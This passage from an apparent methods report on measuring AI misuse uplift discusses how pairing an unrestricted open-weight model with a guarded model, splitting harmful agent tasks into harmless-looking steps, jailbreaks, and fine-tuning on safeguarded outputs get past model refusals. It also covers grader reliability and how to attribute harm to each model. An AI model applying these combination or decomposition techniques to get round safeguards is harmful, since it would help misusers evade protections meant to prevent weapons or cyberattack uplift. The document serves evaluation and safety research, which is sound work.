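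Jones and colleagues concede that their synthetic tasks vary somewhat less than questions written by people. They argue that the tasks still separate stronger attempts from weaker ones, because success rates mostly fall well between 0% and 100%. That doesn't establish that the tasks resemble what misusers want done. Claude 3 Opus wrote the vulnerable-code and hacking tasks and also served as a guarded partner on them, which may have favoured problems that Opus handles well.

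GPT-4's grades are a larger uncertainty. Having experts grade all 12,000 outputs of the vulnerable-code experiment would have cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to judge correctness without help from a language model. They argue that grading errors should affect solo and combined runs equally and so leave the comparison intact, but a program that a stronger model has worked on may look more professional whether or not it works, and a grader that rewards polish would then favour the pair. This bias could plausibly account for Mixtral's 6 points. It seems unlikely to produce a jump from 3.3% to 42.7%, and the human-labelled images show jumps of similar size.

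The researchers also conclude that combined misuse will grow as both kinds of model improve. Their evidence for the guarded models is thin, because Llama 2 70B scored 39.0% with Haiku, 39.3% with Sonnet and 42.7% with Opus, and those differences are about as large as the chance error. Among the weaker models, Llama 2 70B did far better than the smaller Llama 2 models, but partly because the smaller ones refused some requests. Mixtral did worse in combination than the smaller Mistral 7B.

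The percentages don't carry over to current pairs because all of these models are long out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that leading open-weight models had matched the cyber abilities closed models had four to seven months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024, so an unrestricted model today could probably complete many of the 300 tasks alone. Testing a pair on those tasks might then show little gain from combining models, although the total risk would be higher than in 2024.

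It is also unclear whether newer guarded models would refuse the tasks. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the example tasks from Jones and colleagues. In the original measurements, Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet refused essentially every time. Both findings can be right, since they concern different models and perhaps different ways of asking. Anyone who reuses the tasks should first check the refusals again, because a second model is unnecessary if the guarded one answers directly.

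### Pair tests on newer models

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a rerun of the vulnerable-code test on newer models, or a pair test with all the runs listed above on models released in 2026. The closest work is by Brown and colleagues, who paired each of seven guarded models, most of them from 2025, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that answers harmful requests. On the test's 50 harmful multiple-choice biology questions, Qwen alone did about as well as random guessing. Every method could call the guarded model up to twelve times per question, which keeps the comparison with jailbreaks fair.

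| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | With Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

Pairing the models improved most on direct questioning when the guarded model refused most often. GPT-5 scored 1.3% alone and 45.3% with Qwen, even though it answered only about half of the smaller requests. o3-mini mostly answered direct questions, and adding the partner raised its score by about 4 points. The jailbreak column addresses a gap in the older study, which tried only weak jailbreaks and acknowledged that better ones might beat its combinations. Here the best jailbreak beat the pair for every model except GPT-5, often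 by a small margin. An improved version of the pair method narrowed or reversed most of those differences and raised the GPT-5 pair's score to 50.6%.

Brown and colleagues built their questions to have this gap. They kept a question only if weak models usually got it wrong, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused it, and three strong models that didn't refuse it all gave the same answer. About 1% of candidate questions passed. The low solo scores of Qwen and the two Claude models are partly a result of this selection. The filtering didn't use GPT-5, so its score of 1.3% is more informative. The experiment shows that models can complement each other on such questions, but it can't show how common they are among the things misusers want to know.

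The filter also takes the place of the helpful-only run. It shows that strong models without strict refusals agree on an answer, but they could all be wrong, and it doesn't measure how well GPT-5 itself would do without refusals. The protocols that Brown and colleagues list also don't include the weak model working in steps on its own. They tested steps on harmless questions that the strong model was willing to answer, and found that steps lowered its accuracy. That makes it unlikely that steps alone explain the gains, but a run on the harmful questions would have settled this. The gain was smaller on cybersecurity, partly because the guarded models refused those questions less often. There were only 15 cybersecurity questions, so a single answer changes a score by almost 7 points.

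Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, combined two models through training instead of side-by-side use. Their measure shows how a ceiling can enter the result. They take the weak model's improvement and divide it by the gap between the weak model and an unrestricted strong one:

share of the gap recovered = (trained weak model − original weak model) ÷ (strong model − original weak model)

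On eight chemical weapons tasks, Llama 3.3 70B recovered about 39% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet after training on Claude's harmless answers. The ceiling in this comparison was the score of a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because there was no helpful-only score. If the jailbreak made Claude's answers worse, the true gap is wider and the recovered share smaller. The researchers also ran a weak-only baseline, which, like the solo run in steps, checks whether the strong model's answers were necessary.

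For AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, testing a model alone with the task split into steps now looks essential. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces a benchmark of harmful agent tasks and compares how each model does when given the whole task and when given it in steps. Every model completed more of the harmful tasks in steps, refusing only about 2% to 6% of the time. The steps in this benchmark all look harmless by design, whereas the tasks that Claude 3 Opus kept refusing had an openly harmful part. On tasks like the benchmark's, an agent with safeguards may do nearly everything without a partner, and a tester who hadn't tried it alone in steps would credit the whole gain to the pair.

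## Choosing tasks and graders that can show a difference

A pair test can show a gain only on tasks that leave room for improvement. Brown and colleagues require tasks that the unrestricted model fails, the guarded model refuses, and a strong helpful-only model can do. The hypothetical scores below show what a tester would see when all three conditions hold and when one doesn't.

| Set of tasks | Unrestricted model alone | Guarded model alone | Helpful-only version alone | Both models together |
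|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 5% | 2% | 70% | 40% |
| The unrestricted model can do them | 85% | 2% | 90% | 86% |
| The guarded model doesn't refuse | 5% | 68% | 70% | 69% |
| No model can do them | 1% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

Combining the models adds 35 points in the top row and at most 1 point in the others. A tester who looked only at the gain would report no effect for all three faulty task sets, even though in one the unrestricted model can do the harm alone and in another the guarded model's refusals have failed. If no model can do the tasks, they may be too hard for now, or the grader may be marking good answers wrong.

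### Why common misuse tests don't qualify

WMDP is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model from Meta, four open-weight models scored between 78.1% and 86.4% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Of these models, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the questions and the other three refused none. Brown and colleagues found that two guarded models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, also answered more than 99.9% of the questions. Testing a pair of models on WMDP would therefore show almost no gain, even if the same two models could do more together on harder questions.

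HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, is too easy in a different way. Most of the models Brown and colleagues tried, including weak ones, scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime parts after a simple jailbreak.

Scores near zero are hard to interpret without a helpful-only run. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the company's released models scored about 0% on long-form questions about biological threats, against roughly 20% for human experts. The models always refused, so this score doesn't measure what they know. Human scores help a tester judge how hard a task is. Experts average 22% on a virology troubleshooting test that OpenAI uses, so a model that scores 25% is doing about as well as they do.

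Few existing tasks are both difficult and of a kind that models refuse. Brown and colleagues tried difficult maths questions and standard jailbreak requests, but found no question in either source that met both conditions, so they had to make their own.

Tasks that meet all three conditions can still be irrelevant to real harm. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test for AI agents, recommends that each task match one step on a path to harm, so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete the whole path. It also recommends choosing tasks that reveal as little dangerous information as possible. In a pair test, tasks matched to steps also show where on the path a second model helps.

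### From 4,800 candidates to 50 questions

Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more openly harmful ones, then applied a filter for each condition.

| Filter | Questions left | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,800 | |
| Three strong models that don't refuse all choose the same answer | 4,042 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refuses | 1,227 | 30% |
| Weak models answer wrongly in at least 4 of 5 runs | 50 | 4% |

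The 50 are biology questions, and a few cybersecurity questions also passed the filters. The difficulty filter removed by far the most questions. A model that guessed at random among four options would get a question wrong in at least 4 of 5 runs about 63% of the time, so if the weak models had been guessing, hundreds of the 1,227 questions would have passed, but only 50 did. The weak models evidently knew the answers to most of the questions that Claude refused, so a misuser would not have needed a second model for those.

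If combining models added 20 points on the final 50 questions and nothing on the other 1,177, the average gain over all 1,227 would be less than 1 point. The 20-point gain would still matter if misusers got stuck mainly on the hard questions.

To check that the questions measure biology and not a quirk of the filters, Brown and colleagues gave them to ten models that rarely refuse. They compared the models' ranking with a ranking by general biology ability, derived from three existing tests. The rank correlation was 0.94 for the new questions and 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Because there were only ten models, the true values could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.99 for the new questions and from −0.6 to 0.7 for WMDP, by the usual approximation. Even so, the new questions clearly separate strong models from weak ones better than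 WMDP does.

### Which score to subtract

Brown and colleagues define uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the success rate of someone using the guarded model in whatever way the test allows, and r_weak is the success rate of the weak model asked directly. This differs from complementarity, which subtracts the better of the two solo scores. The table works out both for four of the pairs with Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's own score was close to random guessing, so the table assumes 25%, the chance rate with four options.

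| Guarded model | Alone | With Qwen | Gain over Qwen alone | Gain over the better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 45.3% | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 41.6% | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 79.3% | 54.3 | 14.6 |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 82.0% | 57.0 | 4.3 |

By Brown and colleagues' formula, o3-mini gives the most uplift of the four, but nearly all of it comes from o3-mini answering the questions directly. The formula measures marginal risk, meaning what access to the guarded model adds for someone who already has Qwen. It doesn't measure what the combination adds, so a tester who wants to know that should also report the last column.

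GPT-5's 44-point rise shrinks to about 20 points here, because a misuser could have got about 25% by guessing. The improved version of the combination scored 50.6%, about 26 points better than guessing.

### Choosing questions the weak model failed

A weak model can fail a question by bad luck. Suppose it answers a question correctly half the time. The chance that it is wrong in at least 4 of 5 runs is 6 in 32, or about 19%, so some such questions will pass the filter. The model's average score on them is 17% in the runs used for selection and 50% in new runs. If the tester reuses the old runs as the baseline, this 33-point difference, which is due to luck, will look like help from the second model.

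Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, measured this effect in a harmless setting by reanalysing 7,554 public runs of coding agents that worked with and without extra packages of instructions. In cases selected because an agent scored at least 80% without the package, adding it seemed to lower the score by 16.1 points. On runs kept out of the selection, the drop was 0.5 points. Selecting for low scores, as a pair test does, produces the opposite error, making the addition look helpful. They advise scoring on runs that played no part in the selection. They also suggest shuffling the labels "with" and "without" and repeating the analysis, because any gain that remains after shuffling comes from the method.

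The distortion is probably modest in Brown and colleagues' case. The filter would hold the score on the runs used for selection to 20% or less, so a baseline of 25%, the chance rate with four options, would have to come from other runs.

New runs remove the effect of luck, but the remaining questions are still ones that are hard for particular models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering a test by one model's failures can make it unfairly hard for other models built from the same base. Brown and colleagues filtered with Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B and then used Qwen as the partner, so another small model might have answered some of the questions correctly. This is less of a concern because they report similar uplift with other open-weight partners.

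Selecting questions by whether models refuse them can also favour or penalise particular models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety test in Japanese, kept only questions that at least two of five model families refused. It checked for bias by comparing models from those families with three models from outside them on all 2,345 questions. Someone testing pairs of models can make the same comparison by including guarded models that were not used for filtering.

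### When the answer key is wrong

Brown and colleagues' only answer key is the agreement of three strong models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often, so agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models made unrelated mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

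The filter for difficulty makes this worse. If the key is wrong, a weak model that knows the right answer counts as failing, so questions with wrong keys are more likely to survive than sound ones. Suppose 25 of the 1,227 questions (2%) have a wrong key and 10 of them pass the last filter. They would make up 20% of the final 50. The correlation with biology ability doesn't rule this out, because strong models that make the same mistake as the key will score well on that question.

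Something similar seems to have happened to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions whose organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research, checked the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that 29% (give or take 3.7 points) had answers that conflict directly with peer-reviewed literature (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*). It blamed the incentives used to build the test. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers had only a few minutes for each question. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions it reviewed closely. Brown and colleagues' questions may be better or worse, but there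 are only fifty, so two biologists could check them by hand to find out.

### Fifty questions and four options

Brown and colleagues report GPT-5's combined score as 45.3% ± 2.5 points, with up to five attack runs on each question. Repeating the same 50 questions measures how much the models' answers vary, but not how much the score would change with another 50 questions. If every run of a question came out the same way, the standard error would be 7.0 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 32% to 59%. If the runs were completely independent, the standard error would be about 3.1 points. The true standard error is somewhere between these two values, so ±2.5 is too narrow if it is meant to cover the choice of questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing model scores, reports that standard errors that account for repeated runs can be more than three times as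 large as those that don't.

The two versions of the combination scored 45.3% and 50.6%, a difference of fewer than three questions out of 50. A gain of 20 points over guessing is easier to detect, but 50 questions are barely enough even for that.

Testers can calculate in advance how many questions they need. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula and recommends comparing two models question by question instead of comparing their averages. Suppose only the pair succeeds on 20% of the questions, only the weak model succeeds on another 10%, and they do equally well on the rest. Detecting that 10-point gain with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 230 questions. If only the pair succeeds on 30%, and only the weak model still succeeds on 10%, the gain is 20 points and about 70 questions are enough.

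Multiple-choice scores also don't directly measure how much the models know, because some guesses are right. If a pair knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest among four options, its score is k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so a score of 45.3% corresponds to knowing about 27% of the answers. This correction is rough, since the filters favour questions with tempting wrong options, and a model that falls for those does worse than chance. A quick check is to give the models the answer options without the question. Any score above chance then comes from clues in the options.

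A person trying to cause harm needs instructions that work. To measure whether models can provide them, a tester has to grade open-ended answers rather than multiple-choice ones.

### Two graders, two results

Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open-weight models on a guarded model's harmless answers, then graded the trained models' answers to open-ended questions. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the gap between the open-weight model and the strong model that training closes. At 0% the open-weight model did not improve, and at 100% it matched the strong model.

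For example, on the harmless tasks that Kaunismaa and colleagues used to check their graders, the weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.8 out of 8 and the strong one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 2.6. If training had raised Llama's score to 1.5, its PGR would be (1.5 − 0.8) ÷ (2.6 − 0.8), or 39%. Published solutions vetted by experts scored 4.6. If that score were the ceiling instead of Claude's, the same improvement would give a PGR of only 18%.

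Averaging PGR over tasks can also mislead, because dividing by a very small gap between the weak and strong models turns a slight improvement into a huge percentage. Suppose that on one task the weak model scores 2, the strong model 4 and the trained model 3, so the PGR is 50%. On another task they score 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4, so the PGR is 200%. The average is 125%, as if the trained model had overtaken the strong one, but over both tasks together it gained 1.4 points of a 2.2-point gap, or 64%. Kaunismaa and colleagues saw a PGR of about 180% on one task when a newer model supplied the answers. Testers should publish the raw scores for each task along with the average.

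Kaunismaa and colleagues graded answers to eight harmful tasks in two ways. The first, a rubric, counted how many expected technical keywords an answer contained. In the second, a language model compared each answer with reference answers, one part of the task at a time, and judged accuracy, detail and coherence. Averaged over the tasks, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap under the rubric and 38.8% under the comparison.

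The researchers ran two controls: the weak-only baseline, in which the weak model learned from its own answers, and one that used public textbooks. Both used roughly as much text as the main experiment, and both recovered little of the gap or made the model worse on the comparison grader. The strong model's answers therefore seem to account for most of the improvement. The researchers also kept answers to a similar length, because both graders tend to reward longer ones.

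### Which grader to believe

Experts judged which answer would help a misuser more in 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks. The comparison grader agreed with them on 88% of pairs, the rubric on 75%, and a rule that always chose the longer answer on 72%. With 120 pairs, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points, so these results don't show that the rubric is better than choosing the longer answer. The answers came from models of quite different ability, which probably made many pairs easy to judge. Agreement may be lower when two answers are close in quality, as answers from before and after a small improvement often are.

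Kaunismaa and colleagues then had a model plant realistic mistakes in good answers, such as a step out of order, and counted how often the score dropped. The comparison grader's score dropped for only about half of the mistakes (50.9%), and the rubric's for 10.5%. A single mistake of this kind can make a set of instructions useless, so the rubric would often give full marks to an answer that fails.

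The rubric may also favour the trained model. Kaunismaa and colleagues drew its keywords from answers by a helpful-only Claude model, and the trained model had learned from Claude's answers. A model that picks up Claude's vocabulary will match more keywords even if its instructions are no better. On the harmless tasks, the rubric gave the expert-vetted solutions about 40%, the same as untrained Llama, and gave Claude 82%. For these reasons, the 38.8% figure is more trustworthy than the 61.5% figure. It is still uncertain because it depends on a grader that misses half of planted mistakes. Nobody knows whether those misses favour the weak model, the strong one or neither.

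Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted single errors in AI answers to medical questions and found that rubric scores often didn't change. In their illustration, an answer that multiplies a safe dose by a hundred gets the same score as the correct one. Rubrics worked best when they listed the specific facts to check, and were worse at catching errors that their writers hadn't anticipated. The researchers also asked 12 clinicians whether the planted errors were serious, and in 80.3% of the reviews the clinician said that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Testers who plant errors should also ask experts whether the errors are serious, because a grader that ignores a trivial mistake hasn't failed.

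A grader that finds a mistake may still fail to mark it down. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tested AI graders on mathematics, describes cases where the grader names the student's key error and still gives too high a score. Kaunismaa and colleagues' measure accounts for this by counting only mistakes that lower the final score.

A grader can also make a gain appear where there is none. Zhang and Long found three coding tasks whose graders enforced a rule stated only in the instruction package. One task asked for the distance to an earthquake and accepted only the result of a particular map projection, which it never mentioned. Another common method identified the same earthquake but scored zero. Agents gained 74.6 points from the packages across these three tasks, compared with 18.7 points across all tasks, and some of the larger gain probably came from knowing the rule. In a pair test, a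 strong model that happens to follow such a convention would appear to add capability, so the task should state every requirement that the grader enforces.

Developers' checks on their own graders can be limited. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company compared its automatic grader for long-form biological questions with the judgement of one trusted biosecurity expert, then adjusted the grader and the rubric in response to the expert's feedback. One expert's judgement can't show how much experts disagree, and agreement with the person who helped tune a grader is likely to overstate how well it works. A tester should have at least two experts grade a sample of answers that were not used in the tuning. The sample should include answers from every condition in the test, because a grader that is too generous to one condition will distort the measured difference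 between conditions.

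## Calculating how much each model contributes

A tester can use the same few success rates from a pair test to calculate very different figures for each model's contribution. Let V(S) be the success rate of someone who has the set of models S. V(S) is the s(E) of the earlier formulas, except that S contains only models.

The worked example uses the vulnerable-code test, which scored models alone and in pairs on 300 tasks. Llama 2 70B succeeded on 3.3% of the tasks alone, Claude 3 Opus on none, and the two together on 42.7%. V is 0 when no model is used, because the automated procedure writes no program without one. Jones and colleagues published the success rates and their error bars, but not the contributions, shares and ratios calculated from them below.

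### Four measures for one pair

The marginal contribution of a model m to a set of models S is V(S and m together) − V(S), so it depends on which models are already in S. Opus adds 42.7 − 3.3 = 39.4 points for someone who already has Llama. Llama adds 42.7 − 0 = 42.7 points for someone who already has Opus. The two contributions sum to 82.1 points, nearly twice what the pair achieves, because each includes the full joint gain.

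Complementarity, the gain over the better single model, is also 42.7 − 3.3 = 39.4.

The statistical interaction measures how far the joint result departs from the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = V(both) − V(Llama) − V(Opus) + V(no model)

The interaction is also 39.4, but only because Opus scores 0 alone. Claude 3 Haiku scored 3.0% alone and 39.0% with Llama 2 70B, so that pair's complementarity is 35.7 and its interaction is 32.7. If two models each solve the same 25 tasks out of 100, and together solve only those 25, the complementarity is 0 and the interaction is −25. A negative interaction can therefore mean only that the models solve the same tasks.

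The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, divides a joint result among the contributors. The tester imagines the models arriving one at a time, records what each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. With two models there are two orders:

| Order of arrival | Llama adds | Opus adds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, then Opus | 3.3 | 39.4 |
| Opus, then Llama | 42.7 | 0.0 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 23.0 | 19.7 |

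The shares sum to exactly 42.7. When V is 0 with no models, each model's share in a pair is its solo score plus half the interaction. The Shapley value therefore always splits the interaction equally, whichever model did the harder part of the work. Llama's share is 3.3 points larger only because it scored 3.3 points more alone.

These figures are subject to chance error in the success rates. The published standard errors are 1.0 point for Llama alone and 2.9 for the pair. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the 39.4-point gain is √(1.0² + 2.9²), or about 3.1 points, and the 95% range is about 33 to 45. The standard error of Opus's Shapley share is half as large. Even if the three tasks that share each programming problem always succeeded or failed together, the standard error of the gain would be about 5.3 points, far too small for chance to explain the gain.

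### Order of release

Suppose every developer promises not to release a model that adds more than 10 points to what people can already do. Whichever of Llama and Opus comes out second would exceed that limit, though each would be under it alone. If Llama comes out first, it adds 3.3 points and Opus then adds 39.4. If Opus comes out first, it adds nothing and Llama then adds 42.7.

Llama 2 came out in 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, so under this rule Anthropic would have had to hold back Opus. If the dates had been reversed, Meta would have had to hold back Llama 2. Testing the later model makes practical sense because its developer can still decide not to release it. But the result doesn't show that the later model is more dangerous, and the rule rewards developers for releasing early.

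Averaging over both orders removes this dependence on release dates, but some versions of the Shapley value reintroduce it. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), a paper on how to pay people who supply data for AI, describes variants that use a known order. If a tester uses the release dates as that order, only one order remains, and Llama's share is 3.3 and Opus's is 39.4.

### Different partners

How much a model adds also depends on its partner. In this table, the gain is how much Opus adds to the better of the partner's two solo scores, and the ratio is the pair's score divided by that solo score.

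| Partner of Opus | Partner alone | Pair | Gain from Opus | Standard error of the gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

A developer that tested Opus only with Mixtral would report a gain of 6.0 points, and one that tested it only with Llama would report 39.4. The largest gain isn't necessarily the right one to report, because it applies only to someone who has Llama and neither of the other two partner models. All three are open-weight, so someone who can download Llama can probably download the others too. If this person can use only one open-weight model at a time, their best score is 25.3% without Opus (using Mixtral) and 49.7% with it (using Mistral), so Opus adds 24.4 points.

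Even the 24.4 figure is provisional, because a person could use several open-weight models on one task. The four models form 15 sets, and the published results for this test cover seven: the four single models and the three pairs that include Opus. Nobody has reported what the three open-weight models achieve together, with or without Opus. Ten models would form 1,023 sets, so a tester would have to estimate their Shapley shares from a random sample of arrival orders.

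### Points and ratios

Opus's effect on Llama is about one and a half times its effect on Mistral when measured in points, but more than six times when measured as a ratio. The ratio for Llama is also less stable than the gain in points. Changing Llama's 3.3% by one standard error in either direction would put the ratio anywhere from about 10 to 19, while the gain would stay between 38.4 and 40.4 points. The ratio for what Llama adds to Opus is undefined, because it would require dividing by zero.

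For a fixed number of attempts, percentage points measure harm directly, since each extra point means one more success per 100 attempts. Ratios are useful when the task is one step in a chain in which every step must succeed, because doubling the chance of one step doubles the chance of the whole chain, however likely the other steps are.

Order dependence can also disappear when a tester measures contributions as ratios. In a hypothetical attack with two necessary steps, a person without AI has a 10% chance of success at each, so the attack succeeds 1% of the time. A guarded model raises the first step to 80% and refuses to help with the second. An unrestricted model raises the second step to 80% but doesn't help with the first. Either model alone raises the attack's chance of success to 8%, and the two together raise it to 64%. The first model added therefore contributes 7 percentage points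 and the second contributes 56, but each multiplies the chance of success by eight, regardless of order. A threshold between 7 and 56 points would still catch only the second model added, so a developer should say whether its threshold is in points or ratios.

### Where Shapley shares mislead

Shapley shares can make an unnecessary model look important. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) gives the example of two identical models, either of which can score 1 alone. Each gets a Shapley share of ½, although neither adds anything for someone who already has the other. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly considers the added risk minimal when an open model merely repeats capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. That judgement fits the second copy's marginal contribution of 0 rather than its Shapley share of ½.

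Copies also distort the shares of other models. Suppose someone publishes an exact duplicate of Llama 2 70B under another name. The duplicate doesn't let people do anything new, but the 42.7 points are now divided among three models. Opus adds nothing when it comes first and 39.4 points otherwise. It now comes first in only a third of the orders, so its share rises from 19.7 to 26.3. Llama's share falls from 23.0 to 8.2, and the duplicate also gets 8.2. If regulators limited Shapley shares to 10 points, publishing the duplicate would bring Llama under the limit.

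Shapley values can also understate the importance of a model that is hard to replace. You simulated a small group of models that included a dominant model, its clone and a niche specialist. The clone got a large Shapley share and the specialist a small one, although the specialist was the hardest to replace. In misuse testing, this could happen to a model that helps with one rare but dangerous task in a large set, because it would add very little to the average score.

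You's measure is the part of a model's responses that no fixed random mixture of the other models reproduces on average. It identifies clones, but it wouldn't detect the kind of gain that Jones and colleagues found, where the contribution of Opus rose from 0 to 39.4 points once Llama was available, because adding models to the comparison can only lower the measure. You's tests covered text and image classifiers and traffic forecasts, not misuse.

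The choice of measure therefore depends on the decision:

| Decision | Measure |
|---|---|
| Whether to release a new model | Its marginal contribution to everything people can already use |
| Whether to withdraw or restrict an existing model | The fall in V when the tester removes that model from the full set |
| Which pairs to study more closely | Complementarity, with its standard error |
| Whether two models' effects simply add up | The interaction |
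| How developers should split a shared cost, such as joint monitoring | Shapley shares, with near-copies counted as one model |

The second decision also depends on whether anyone can act on the result. Removing Llama would lower the pair's success rate to zero, while removing Opus would lower it only to 3.3%, but only Opus's developer can still withdraw its model.

### From success rates to expected harm

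A success rate describes test tasks and leaves out how many people will try something similar and how much damage they will do. Two linked papers from December 2025, both led by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, estimate these other quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains the approach and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, counts this work among the small number of methods that exist so far. The papers treat misuse risk as a product of four factors:

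expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The researchers estimate an attack's chance of success by splitting it into necessary steps and multiplying their probabilities, each conditional on the previous step having succeeded. They then link the factors to benchmark scores. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, they asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate each factor for attackers with an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. A simulation combines the experts' estimates, including their uncertainty, into a range for the total.

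For the other eight scenarios, language models made the estimates in place of human experts. But in the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the language models did, in some cases more than ten times larger. Estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, but the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

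An invented example shows how the pair's scores would enter the formula. Suppose 100 people each make 5 attempts a year, and each success costs victims $20,000. Suppose also that the success rates from the vulnerable-code test apply to one step of the attack, and that the other steps together succeed 10% of the time.

| | Attackers | Chance at the tested step | Successes per year | Expected harm |
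|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 100 | 3.3% | 1.65 | $33,000 |
| Llama and Opus | 100 | 42.7% | 21.35 | $427,000 |
| Llama and Opus, with more attackers | 150 | 42.7% | 32.03 | $640,500 |

In the second row, harm and the success rate both rise 13-fold. In the third, easier attacks have attracted 50 more people, and harm is 19 times what it was with Llama alone. The SaferAI method doesn't link the success rate to the number of attackers, though the researchers acknowledge that a higher chance of success could be expected to attract more of them. The example also leaves out the hardest part, judging how a benchmark score relates to success in a real attack.

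*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm can be unlikely in any one interaction and still be likely over a year, because the chances accumulate across people and time. It also notes that an event missing from the data can still have a nonzero probability. Opus failed all 300 tasks alone, but by the usual 95% limit that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%. The difference between 0% and 1% hardly matters when calculating each model's contribution, but over 100,000 attempts a 1% success rate would produce about 1,000 successes.

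Small tests cause a similar problem. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, report that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 runs, with an interval of roughly 3% to 56% for the true rate. Any harm estimate that multiplies by this rate has a range of about 20-fold, even before including the uncertainty in the other three factors.

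### Dividing the harm among factors and among models

The SaferAI researchers also use Shapley values, but to divide an increase in risk among the four factors. Because the factors multiply, they work with logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. Each factor's share is then proportional to the logarithm of its growth, and the order in which the factors change no longer matters. In the third row of the example, the chance of success grew 12.9-fold and the number of attackers 1.5-fold, so their shares are about 86% and 14%.

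These percentages don't show which model was responsible. To work that out, the tester has to estimate expected harm separately for each set of models and use those estimates as V in the formulas. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does something comparable for groups of AI agents. It defines the value of a set of actions as the risk they add to a safe baseline, then uses Shapley values to divide up the total. Taking logarithms of expected harm would often fail here, because a guarded model may do no harm alone, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

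### Putting other models into the baseline

The SaferAI models use a no-AI baseline, in which any AI that attackers have is too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark tasks. To find what one new model adds to existing ones, an assessor would have to estimate all four factors again for attackers who use everything now available, because other models may already have changed the number of attackers and attempts as well as the chance of success.

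The benchmark scores would also need to measure combinations of models. The December 2025 estimates for the best available AI used one score from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 55% of the tasks on the Cybench benchmark, and another from an OpenAI coding agent, which completed 12.5% on BountyBench. Each score informed different risk factors, so the hypothetical attacker already had the better of two models for different parts of the job. The resulting increase in risk can't be attributed to either model alone.

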